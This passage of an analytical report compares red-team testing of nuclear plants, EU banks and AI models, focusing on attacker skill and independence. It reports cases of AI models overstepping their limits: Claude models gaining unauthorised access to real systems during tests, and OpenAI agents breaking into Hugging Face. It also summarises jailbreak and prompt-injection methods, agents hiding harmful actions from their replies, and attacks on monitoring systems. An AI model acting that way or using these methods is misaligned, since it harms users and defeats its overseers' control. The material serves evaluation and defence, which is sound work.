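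The industry pays for this force, which follows NRC specifications in its attacks (NRC 2013). In 2004 the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply and manage the attackers. Wackenhut was also guarding about half the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained of a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman, which it also published. The Energy Department had offered to supply attackers, and the NRC's inspector general later examined how the NRC had handled that offer.

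Wackenhut had reasons to distort results in both directions. A successful attack on a plant it guarded could embarrass the company, while one on a plant guarded by a competitor could help it win business. About half the plants were in each group, so anyone with the full results could have checked whether the attackers did better against competitors. Outsiders couldn't, because the NRC keeps the details of individual inspections secret.

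Today the nuclear industry manages both of the teams that attack its plants in these tests. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. The NRC relies on three sensible protections against bias. Its inspectors and special-operations advisers oversee the attackers, it provides the laser gear, and it has traditionally written the scenarios itself.

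### Fewer defeats

Attackers now seldom win these exercises. In 2025 the NRC held 33, including some at a nuclear fuel facility, and judged the defence effective in 30. It rated the defence "ineffective" in two, where the attackers simulated destroying a whole target set, and "marginal" in one, where they destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. In 2024, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, it held 38 exercises and rated the defence ineffective in none, but couldn't determine the outcome of four.

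The attackers therefore won 2 of 71 exercises over the two years, or about 3 per cent. If the four uncertain exercises also counted as wins for the attackers, the figure would be 8 per cent. Lyman puts the share of plants that fail each year at 5 to 10 per cent, which is higher partly because each plant went through two exercises and could fail either one.

The large fall from 47 per cent came while the attackers were supposedly getting better. The most likely explanation is that the defenders improved even more. By 2006 the industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since the attacks of September 2001, and plants had added barriers, detection equipment and guards. But the threat, the equipment and the way the NRC wrote scenarios also changed, so we can't tell from the figures whether the new attackers were better or worse than the old ones, or by how much.

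The results are also weak evidence about any one plant. Suppose a plant has a one-in-ten chance of losing each exercise. With two exercises every three years, it would have a 53 per cent chance of going nine years without a loss (0.9⁶). With one exercise every three years, as in the cycle that began in 2026, the chance would be 73 per cent (0.9³).

NRC staff wanted to keep two exercises in each inspection. King (2026) pointed out in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* that a single exercise can end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners nevertheless limited each inspection to one exercise.

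### Handing the exercises to the plants

The commissioners also went further than the staff had proposed. In April 2026 they decided that after the current three-year cycle the NRC should stop running exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They told the staff to prepare to move away from the attackers and laser gear that the NRC now provides.

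Plants already hold their own annual exercises, so the new system could test each site often while its attackers practise less. If a plant uses its own guards as attackers once a year, they will have the gaps in practice that greatly weakened skills in the laboratory studies. The owners could avoid this by continuing to share a travelling team, and Entergy and NextEra already have one.

The case for the change is reasonable. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections will use about half the previous resources and concentrate on what matters most. King argued that labelling exercises effective or ineffective had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. Owners who expect to learn from an exercise may be more willing to try attacks that could beat them.

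But none of the three protections against bias applies to exercises that plants run themselves. Lyman calls the change legally dubious, because Congress told the NRC to conduct the evaluations and limit conflicts of interest. The agency replied that such conflicts will matter much less once exercises are for training rather than graded pass or fail, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. That is partly true, but an owner who has to pay for new barriers after a bad exercise still has a reason to prefer an easy one.

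Dropping the labels also ends the yearly count of defeats. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but a decline will be harder to see without that count.

Two smaller changes could narrow what the exercises test. The industry is developing a scoring method that would cap how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. The NRC also plans to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entering through narrow "unattended openings" in a security boundary. King says this may create a "perception" that the exercises leave parts of the threat untested. That would be true of the dropped tactics, although inspectors will still check those routes for weaknesses by other means.

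### Threat-led tests at banks

In threat-led penetration testing, a red team attacks a bank's live systems using the methods of adversaries likely to target it. The European Central Bank created a common framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) then made them compulsory for financial firms that authorities select largely for their importance to the financial system and their technological risk. The European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

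A firm must hold a test at least every three years unless its national authority decides otherwise, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. Before the attack, an intelligence provider studies who might target the firm and how, and the testers build their scenarios from that research.

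This lets the bank tests replicate current threats better than the nuclear ones do. A new method of theft can appear in a bank's next test without a regulator first revising a national list. But two banks may face very different attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. The nuclear plants' fixed threat makes comparison easier but is slower to change.

DORA requires testers to be of the "highest suitability and reputability" and to have demonstrable expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-team testing. These are sensible hiring requirements, but they don't guarantee recent practice. A consultant with an excellent record may have spent the past year managing other consultants. A supervisor could check for skill decay by asking when each tester last carried out an attack, and with which techniques.

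The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and the firm avoids conflicts of interest, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. All of them must use an outside provider of threat intelligence.

With one test every three years, a smaller bank could therefore go nine years between tests by an outside red team. If its own testers return to other jobs between tests, they go three years without practice. An external team that tests four banks a year could cover twelve banks on the same cycle, starting a new attack every three months.

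### What the two systems do about skill and independence

| | Nuclear plants until 2028 | Nuclear plants afterwards | EU banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Two travelling teams managed by the industry | Probably chosen by the plant | External testers, or approved staff at some firms |
| Source of the attack | NRC, with a growing role for the plant | Plant, within the design basis threat | External threat intelligence |
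| Main check on skill | Training, rehearsal and NRC oversight | Not yet settled | Expertise and reputation |
| Main check on independence | NRC oversees the attackers and approves scenarios | NRC observes | Authority oversees the test, and outsiders attack at set intervals |

The travelling nuclear teams come closest to the kind of practice the laboratory evidence supports for maintaining skill, because they attack regularly and rehearse each mission. The bank rules do more to bring in outsiders, but a large bank still chooses and pays its external testers, so like other consultants they have an incentive to be lenient.

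No published result from either system isolates the effect of attacker training. TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark, and banks keep their detailed findings confidential. The Bank of England publishes recurring weaknesses found through CBEST, its similar scheme, but these describe the banks' defences rather than the testers' performance.

The NRC could compare its two teams directly by giving one extra training and assigning both to plants at random, but counting victories would take far too long. If the ordinary team won 3 per cent of exercises and the better-trained team won 6 per cent, the NRC would need about 745 exercises for each team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At the 2025 rate of 33 exercises a year, completing both teams' exercises would take about 45 years.

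A more detailed score would give results sooner. Observers could record how far the attackers got before the guards noticed them, how long they survived and how much of the target set they destroyed. The NRC would have to start recording these details before 2028, while it still runs the exercises and both teams still travel.

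## Competitions and experiments with human attackers on AI systems

A test attack on an AI model can take just a minute and damages nothing, so researchers can collect more attempts in a day than the NRC could in decades. Most of their experiments involve jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is mainly a danger for AI agents, models that can use tools on a person's behalf, because a hijacked agent can send out private files or delete a calendar.

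### Stored attacks and people who adapt

The easiest way to test a model is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it. Every model gets the same test, and the tester needs no attack skill. Because the stored attacks don't change, a lower success rate on a new model than on an old one means the attacks have become obsolete, not that anyone's skill has decayed.

A person can look at a failed attempt, guess why it failed and change it. A good score against a fixed set of attacks is useful because it shows that a model resists old attacks, which many real attackers will reuse. But only an attacker who adapts to the defence can show much about what a determined adversary would achieve.

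In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared existing attacks on AI agents with new ones. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent comes across a planted attack while carrying out an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

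The red team developed its attacks on a random selection of office tasks, and the institute scored them on other office tasks, so the attackers couldn't do well just by tailoring an attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which include banking and travel. But CAISI doesn't report how many people worked on the attacks or for how long, so nobody can tell how much of the 70-point gain came from skill and how much from effort.

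Repeating an attack also helps, because a model may respond differently to the same input. On five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent with a single attempt and 80 per cent with 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance on every task, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some of the tasks must have been much harder than others. An attacker would probably have to change the attack to succeed on the hardest ones.

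In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. The methods ranged from automated search to attack models trained by reinforcement learning. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. One defence had let through only 2 per cent of AgentDojo's stored attacks, but an adaptive search beat it 96 per cent of the time.

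A test of a defence called MELON gives a rough idea of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Against one model, a search without any information about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. A search with full details of the defence succeeded 95 per cent of the time, so most of the success came from persistent searching.

The researchers made these tests deliberately severe, allowing themselves a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, so a company worried mainly about casual misuse may see results closer to the old figures near zero.

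### One attacker or five hundred

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, whom they could compare with the automated search on 29 scenarios. In each of these scenarios, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them with up to 800 tries at each.

The crowd did far better than any one person who took the whole test. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

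A crowd can get a perfect score even if each attacker is unlikely to succeed. If 300 people try a scenario and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. A crowd could also get a perfect score if different people were good at different scenarios. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Shorter successful prompts earned more points, so people with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting versions of it, and the two challenges may have attracted different people. A red team that reports its success rate per attempt has the same problem, because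 the figure depends heavily on what its members do after they first succeed.

### Whether a few people do most of the damage

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public attack contests, has held two large competitions on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the larger one, which ran for a month in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by getting them to disclose another patient's medical records. New scenarios appeared each week.

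Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on its successor, which had $40,000 in prizes. Winning was usually harder, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

| | Spring 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
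| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions. In the later one, their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, since the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked for some of the usual filters to be switched off.

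In the successor, the top 50 participants, about 11 per cent of the total, accounted for roughly 88 per cent of both attempts and successes, averaging about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

If the top 50 participants made 88 per cent of the attempts and had 88 per cent of the successes, they succeeded in about 3 per cent of their attempts, the same rate as everyone else. They seem to have won mainly by trying 60 times as often, though Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

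This calculation could miss some real skill. The 88 per cent is approximate, and the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes. The busiest participants may also have moved on to harder targets after beating the easy ones, which would have lowered their success rate.

Skill is easier to see in who invented the most useful attacks. Five families of attack worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four each came from a single person, and the largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers identified the families by similar wording, so they may have missed people who had the same idea but expressed it differently. Even so, a red team that loses one member could lose most of its best ideas, unless it has kept good records.

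The difficulty of the target also affects how well an attack works on other models. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A team that practises only on easy targets may collect many attacks that fail against a strong one. The Pentagon's busy red teams similarly had little reason to try anything difficult while simple attacks kept working.

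The stored attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this difference arises because the researchers included 344 attacks that had succeeded against the older model in the competition, but chose none for succeeding against the newer one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests partly because models increasingly resist known attacks, which makes stored sets less informative.

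Easy targets also make it hard to tell good attackers from poor ones. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, describe a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent solved the first task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last. A test made up of tasks like the first would give a rusty team and a well-practised one nearly the same score. (Some players may have missed the last task because they ran out of time.)

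### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that worked with the Americans on the hijacking tests, measures how long its experts take to defeat a model's safeguards. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

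The institute's Xander Davies gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so he is probably describing the same two models. The safeguards improved a lot, but a determined attacker could still jailbreak the better-protected model in a working day.

The improvement is also uneven. The experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Davies adds that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. He attributes the stronger safeguards to companies' investment in them and finds little connection between how strong a model's safeguards are and how capable it is.

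The newest figures don't show a clear further rise. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI documentation cited by Penligent, a security vendor. These tests concerned cyber-attacks, so their times aren't directly comparable with those for biological misuse.

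*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the group ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

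The British experts may be better attackers than the FAR.AI team, or they may have had better access. But OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks the British experts reported before it released GPT-5.6, so the two teams probably faced different defences. A fair comparison would give both teams the same version of the model and the same number of hours.

The time experts need to break a model's safeguards depends on their skill as well as on the model. If a team needs ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another six months later, the time has risen 42-fold. For a team of constant skill, though, the safeguards have become 84 times harder to beat if practice has made the experts twice as fast in the meantime, and only 21 times harder if they have been idle and work half as fast. Davies says that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve, so the 42-fold figure probably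 understates the progress. The institute could check by occasionally timing its experts on an unchanged old model, without letting them reuse their earlier attacks.

### Whether newcomers find what regulars miss

The case for a standing team assumes that long experience helps. The opposite is also plausible, since regulars may already have found everything they are likely to find. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each software flaw they report, offer a way to test this.

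Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards barely make up for this. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain, and companies have a reason to attract as many people as possible.

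This supports bringing in new people, but they can be experienced, like consultants who move between clients. People who move to a new target also do better because its easy flaws are still there, so their success doesn't show whether they would notice flaws that the regulars had missed on an old target.

A single tester finds fewer new flaws over time because she soon finds most of those that suit her methods, and the rest are hard for her to find. Suppose a system has ten flaws. Each day, she has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the five that suit her methods and a 1 per cent chance of finding each of the other five. On average, she finds 4.9 flaws in her first ten days and 0.9 in the next ten.

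Now suppose a newcomer takes over for the second ten days. He is just as skilled, but two of the five flaws that suit his methods are hard for her to find. He finds an average of 2.2 new flaws. Even if his daily chances were half of hers, he would find 1.5, still more than the 0.9 she would have found by staying. If he had the same skill and exactly the same methods as her, he would also find 0.9.

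In this example the newcomer helps only because he searches differently, and being new to the system adds nothing. A standing team could get much of the same benefit by recruiting people with different backgrounds and swapping their targets. But the example leaves out learning. A tester who spends ten days on a complicated system may come to understand it well enough to find flaws he couldn't have found at the start, so the regular may be the better choice for the second ten days.

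The AI experiments give some support to the idea of diminishing returns. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries at a scenario. The researchers think it would do much better with several fresh starts, because results varied widely between runs. Restarting a search program is somewhat like adding a newcomer to a team, though a program's search patterns may differ from a person's habits.

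By contrast, successes in the Gray Swan successor rose roughly in line with attempts, but that doesn't show whether returns diminished. Participants could move freely among models and scenarios, so they didn't have to keep working on one target. The organisers also removed only exact duplicates, so someone who had found a good attack could alter it slightly and score again. The count of successes could therefore keep rising even if nobody was finding new weaknesses. To test for diminishing returns, the organisers would have to count the different kinds of attack each person found on each model.

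### Testing the same attackers again

None of these competitions measured skill decay, because their published results don't compare the same people before and after a break.

Gray Swan may already have some of the data, because it ran both competitions on the same platform. It could compare the results of anyone who entered both. But the models, scenarios and rules all changed between the two, and the people who returned were probably the keenest and may have practised elsewhere.

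A planned retest would be much better. The organisers could invite a random half of the participants back after one month and the other half after six. Both groups would attack the same open-weight model, which can be downloaded and kept unchanged, in new scenarios of the original kind. Only the early attempts should count, since people relearn quickly. The organisers would also need to ask how much each person had practised during the gap, and to test a new group of beginners at each date. If the later beginners did better, useful attack methods had probably become common knowledge.

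If a six-month break cut the success rate from 6 to 3 per cent of attempts, the organisers would need about 745 attempts from each group to detect the drop, the same number as in the NRC example. Participants would make that many in a few hours at the successor's pace. In practice the study would need many more attempts, from perhaps a hundred or more people in each group, because one person's attempts resemble each other and a few very active participants could otherwise decide the result.

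## How AI developers organise their red teams

AI developers organise red teaming in five main ways, and a company can use several at once. They employ a permanent central team, place specialists in the groups that build each product, call on a list of outside experts, let contractors or government institutes test a model before release, or pay bounties to people who report flaws. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, which rarely publish how many red teamers they have, how long those people stay or how many hours a year they spend attacking models.

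### Permanent teams

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team at first attacked mostly older kinds of machine-learning model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or a little under two operations a month. They all work for Microsoft, so this is the company's own account.

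The team starts each operation with the harm a product could cause, then works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. It usually attacks the whole product rather than the model alone. In one operation, the team found a model that refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across an image. In another, it found a video tool running an outdated component, which an attacker could have used to reach Microsoft's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The team calls in specialists for subjects such as medicine because its own members can't always judge how dangerous an answer is.

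This steady flow of work should keep the team in practice, but the number of operations doesn't show how much practice each person gets. Suppose an operation takes four people three weeks. Eighty operations would then take 960 person-weeks over about 200 weeks, the equivalent of about five people attacking full-time. In a team of 20, each member would spend an average of only about a quarter of their time attacking. The paper lists 26 authors, but it doesn't give the size of the team, and some of those listed may not carry out attacks.

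The team records each attack in a standard form that covers the system, the person the team is imitating, the steps, the weakness and the resulting harm. A newcomer could use such a record to repeat the image attack after its inventor had left, but the record probably can't preserve the instinct that led somebody to try an image.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks first, since real attackers mostly use them and they often work as well as sophisticated ones. This is good advice for replicating common threats, but it could leave Microsoft's red team short of practice at difficult attacks, as the Pentagon's overworked teams were. The team's workload has grown too. Microsoft now builds too many AI products for the team to test entirely by hand, so it relies partly on automated tools.

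Microsoft's AI red team only looks for risks, and the product groups have to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say which executive the team answers to or whether it can delay a launch. A red team that can't delay a launch depends on someone senior taking its findings seriously.

Anthropic has an internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the report. Anthropic showed METR unpublished material, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees.

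In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In response, it added tests, including a misconfigured hacking task that the model can't solve within the rules. This suggests a gap in coverage rather than a decline in testers' skill, because Anthropic had to write a kind of test it hadn't been using.

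Google and Meta are harder to compare with the others. Google published an account of its AI red team in 2023, which OpenAI has cited as an example of industry practice. In a month-long pilot in early 2026 for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot concerned what outsiders could see, and it doesn't show how often Google's and Meta's own staff attack their models.

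### Specialists in product groups

Some testing at Microsoft happens outside the central team. Partner teams run standard safety benchmarks, for example, and the Office of Responsible AI helps define what counts as harm. Specialists embedded in a product group would know its system far better than visiting testers could. They could also delay a release informally by persuading colleagues that a fix isn't ready, though those colleagues usually have a launch date to meet.

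Embedding attackers in product groups is probably the design most vulnerable to turnover. If a company has one attacker in each of ten groups and two resign, two groups are left without an attacker, whereas in a central team of ten the remaining eight could share the work. A lone specialist also has no colleagues to learn new attacks from, and may attack only in the weeks before a launch.

Companies can also borrow staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The move shows that a developer can assign many people to security at short notice, although Anthropic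 had to pause most new product features to do so. The work was mainly defensive, so it doesn't show how well borrowed engineers attack.

### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign. Staff first decide which risks matter most and choose testers to suit them. The priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. OpenAI then picks which version of the model the testers will attack and gives them an interface, instructions and usually a set format for recording their findings.

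Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm it could do if someone bypassed them, but the company may change the model so much before launch that the findings become obsolete. If testers wait for the finished product, they can test it with all its safeguards in place, but the public is already using it by then.

The main argument for a roster of outside experts is the range of subjects it can cover. OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that no single organisation could easily hire world-class experts in every subject that matters to AI safety. For example, a company might need a virologist, an election lawyer and a Basque speaker in the same month, and then not need them again until it tests its next model.

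The subject experts who test OpenAI's models keep up their knowledge in their ordinary jobs, but not necessarily their attack skill. A chemist who works in a laboratory all year can still recognise a dangerous recipe but may have forgotten how to phrase a request so that the model provides one. Ahmad and colleagues describe instructions for the testers but no practice session or skill check before a campaign. OpenAI could pair the chemist with somebody who attacks models every week.

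The need for expert judgement also seems to be growing. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, red-teamers will need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous and will have to work harder to break the safeguards. Losing one of the few people who can judge an advanced biology answer would then weaken a red team more than losing someone who knows a clever trick.

OpenAI keeps some of what departing experts know by turning their attacks into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples, then used GPT-4 again to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. The company can easily run such a set on every later model. However, CAISI found that stored attacks become less useful as models change.

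Outside experts can change a product before launch. DALL-E testers bypassed a filter for sexual images by naming things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release. But the company decided what to fix and when to launch. Some testers had reasons to stay on good terms with it, because early access can help their own research or business. Ahmad and colleagues list this advantage as a risk mainly because it is unfair to competitors, but it could also make testers reluctant to criticise.

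### Contractors and government institutes

A contractor who tests models for several developers gets more practice than any one of them could provide, much like consultants hired to attack banks. METR is the best-documented case in AI. From March to early November 2026, it listed eight pieces of work on Anthropic or OpenAI: four reviews of risk reports, two tests of models before release, and two exercises in which its staff attacked software that monitors a company's own AI agents for misbehaviour.

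In March METR described a red-teaming exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The attackers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This is decent evidence that outsiders can find something useful in three weeks, even at a company with its own security staff. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had published how many vulnerabilities their own attackers found in the same period.

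METR's staff evidently have plenty to do, but much of it is reading and analysis, which may not keep their attack skills in practice. If the same person carried out both exercises and attacked nothing in between, they went roughly seven months without practice. In the laboratory studies, people lost about half of their gains in accuracy over a gap that long.

Government institutes do similar work. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Anthropic says the American and British institutes have materially improved the security of its systems. An institute that attacks models from several companies can keep its experts in practice all year and compare the companies' safeguards. When one of those experts leaves for a developer, the institute loses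 that comparative knowledge to the developer.

The American institute has also used a contractor. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced in 2025 that developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale presented this as cheaper than a government building its own testing operation. But if developers can withhold bad results, the results the government sees will tend to make the models look better than they are.

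None of this testing seems to give outsiders the power to stop a release. When the British institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI blocked the reported attacks and chose to release the model. That may well have been reasonable, because a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can beat it in a few hours.

### Bounties

A bounty costs a developer little until somebody finds a flaw, and people all over the world can try. The hunters have to maintain their own skills. Those who attack many companies' products may be in excellent practice, but others spend only an afternoon looking. If a good hunter loses interest and stops, the company keeps the reports she filed but loses any half-finished ideas, and it may not notice that she has left.

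Bounty hunters also have the least influence over a release. They often see a product only after it is public and rarely know when the next one will launch. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted stronger legal protection for outside testers. Software researchers already had better arrangements for reporting flaws and more legal protection than people who tested general-purpose AI. The lack of such protection gives skilled attackers a good reason to practise on something else.

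### The criticism of one-off tests

At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the industry's exercises and the research on them in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They concluded that red-teaming has its uses, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues object to stopping after the first exercise.

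Developers acknowledge that their red-teaming has limits. Ahmad and colleagues write that a test at one point in time can miss risks, and that its results may no longer apply after the company changes the model. They also say that red-teaming needs outside standards and a way to hold companies accountable for what testers find. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that each repair can create new risks, so they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

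A company can repeat its tests many times and still be judging its own results. More rounds also don't help much if the attackers have too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time.

Tests can also come too late. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, because developers already use them internally. A test in the last two weeks before launch can't prevent an accident two months earlier, so someone would have to monitor the model while the company trains it.

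### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

OpenAI learned how little outsiders can do in a short visit after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back, for six days in all. The researchers had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. (Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, which is worth knowing when reading its criticism.)

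In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic carried out a large part of its commitment within about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. That access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

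METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them. The terms could have been more restrictive. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* repeats a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

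METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, before it had embedded staff, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the small sample in a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. A red team employed by the company would find it much harder to publish this criticism.

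Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews narrow questions and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on projects that include adversarial testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture has more to lose than METR from a damning report, though Faculty may still do honest work.

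Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says a team that size will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of resident examiners, but Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of them.

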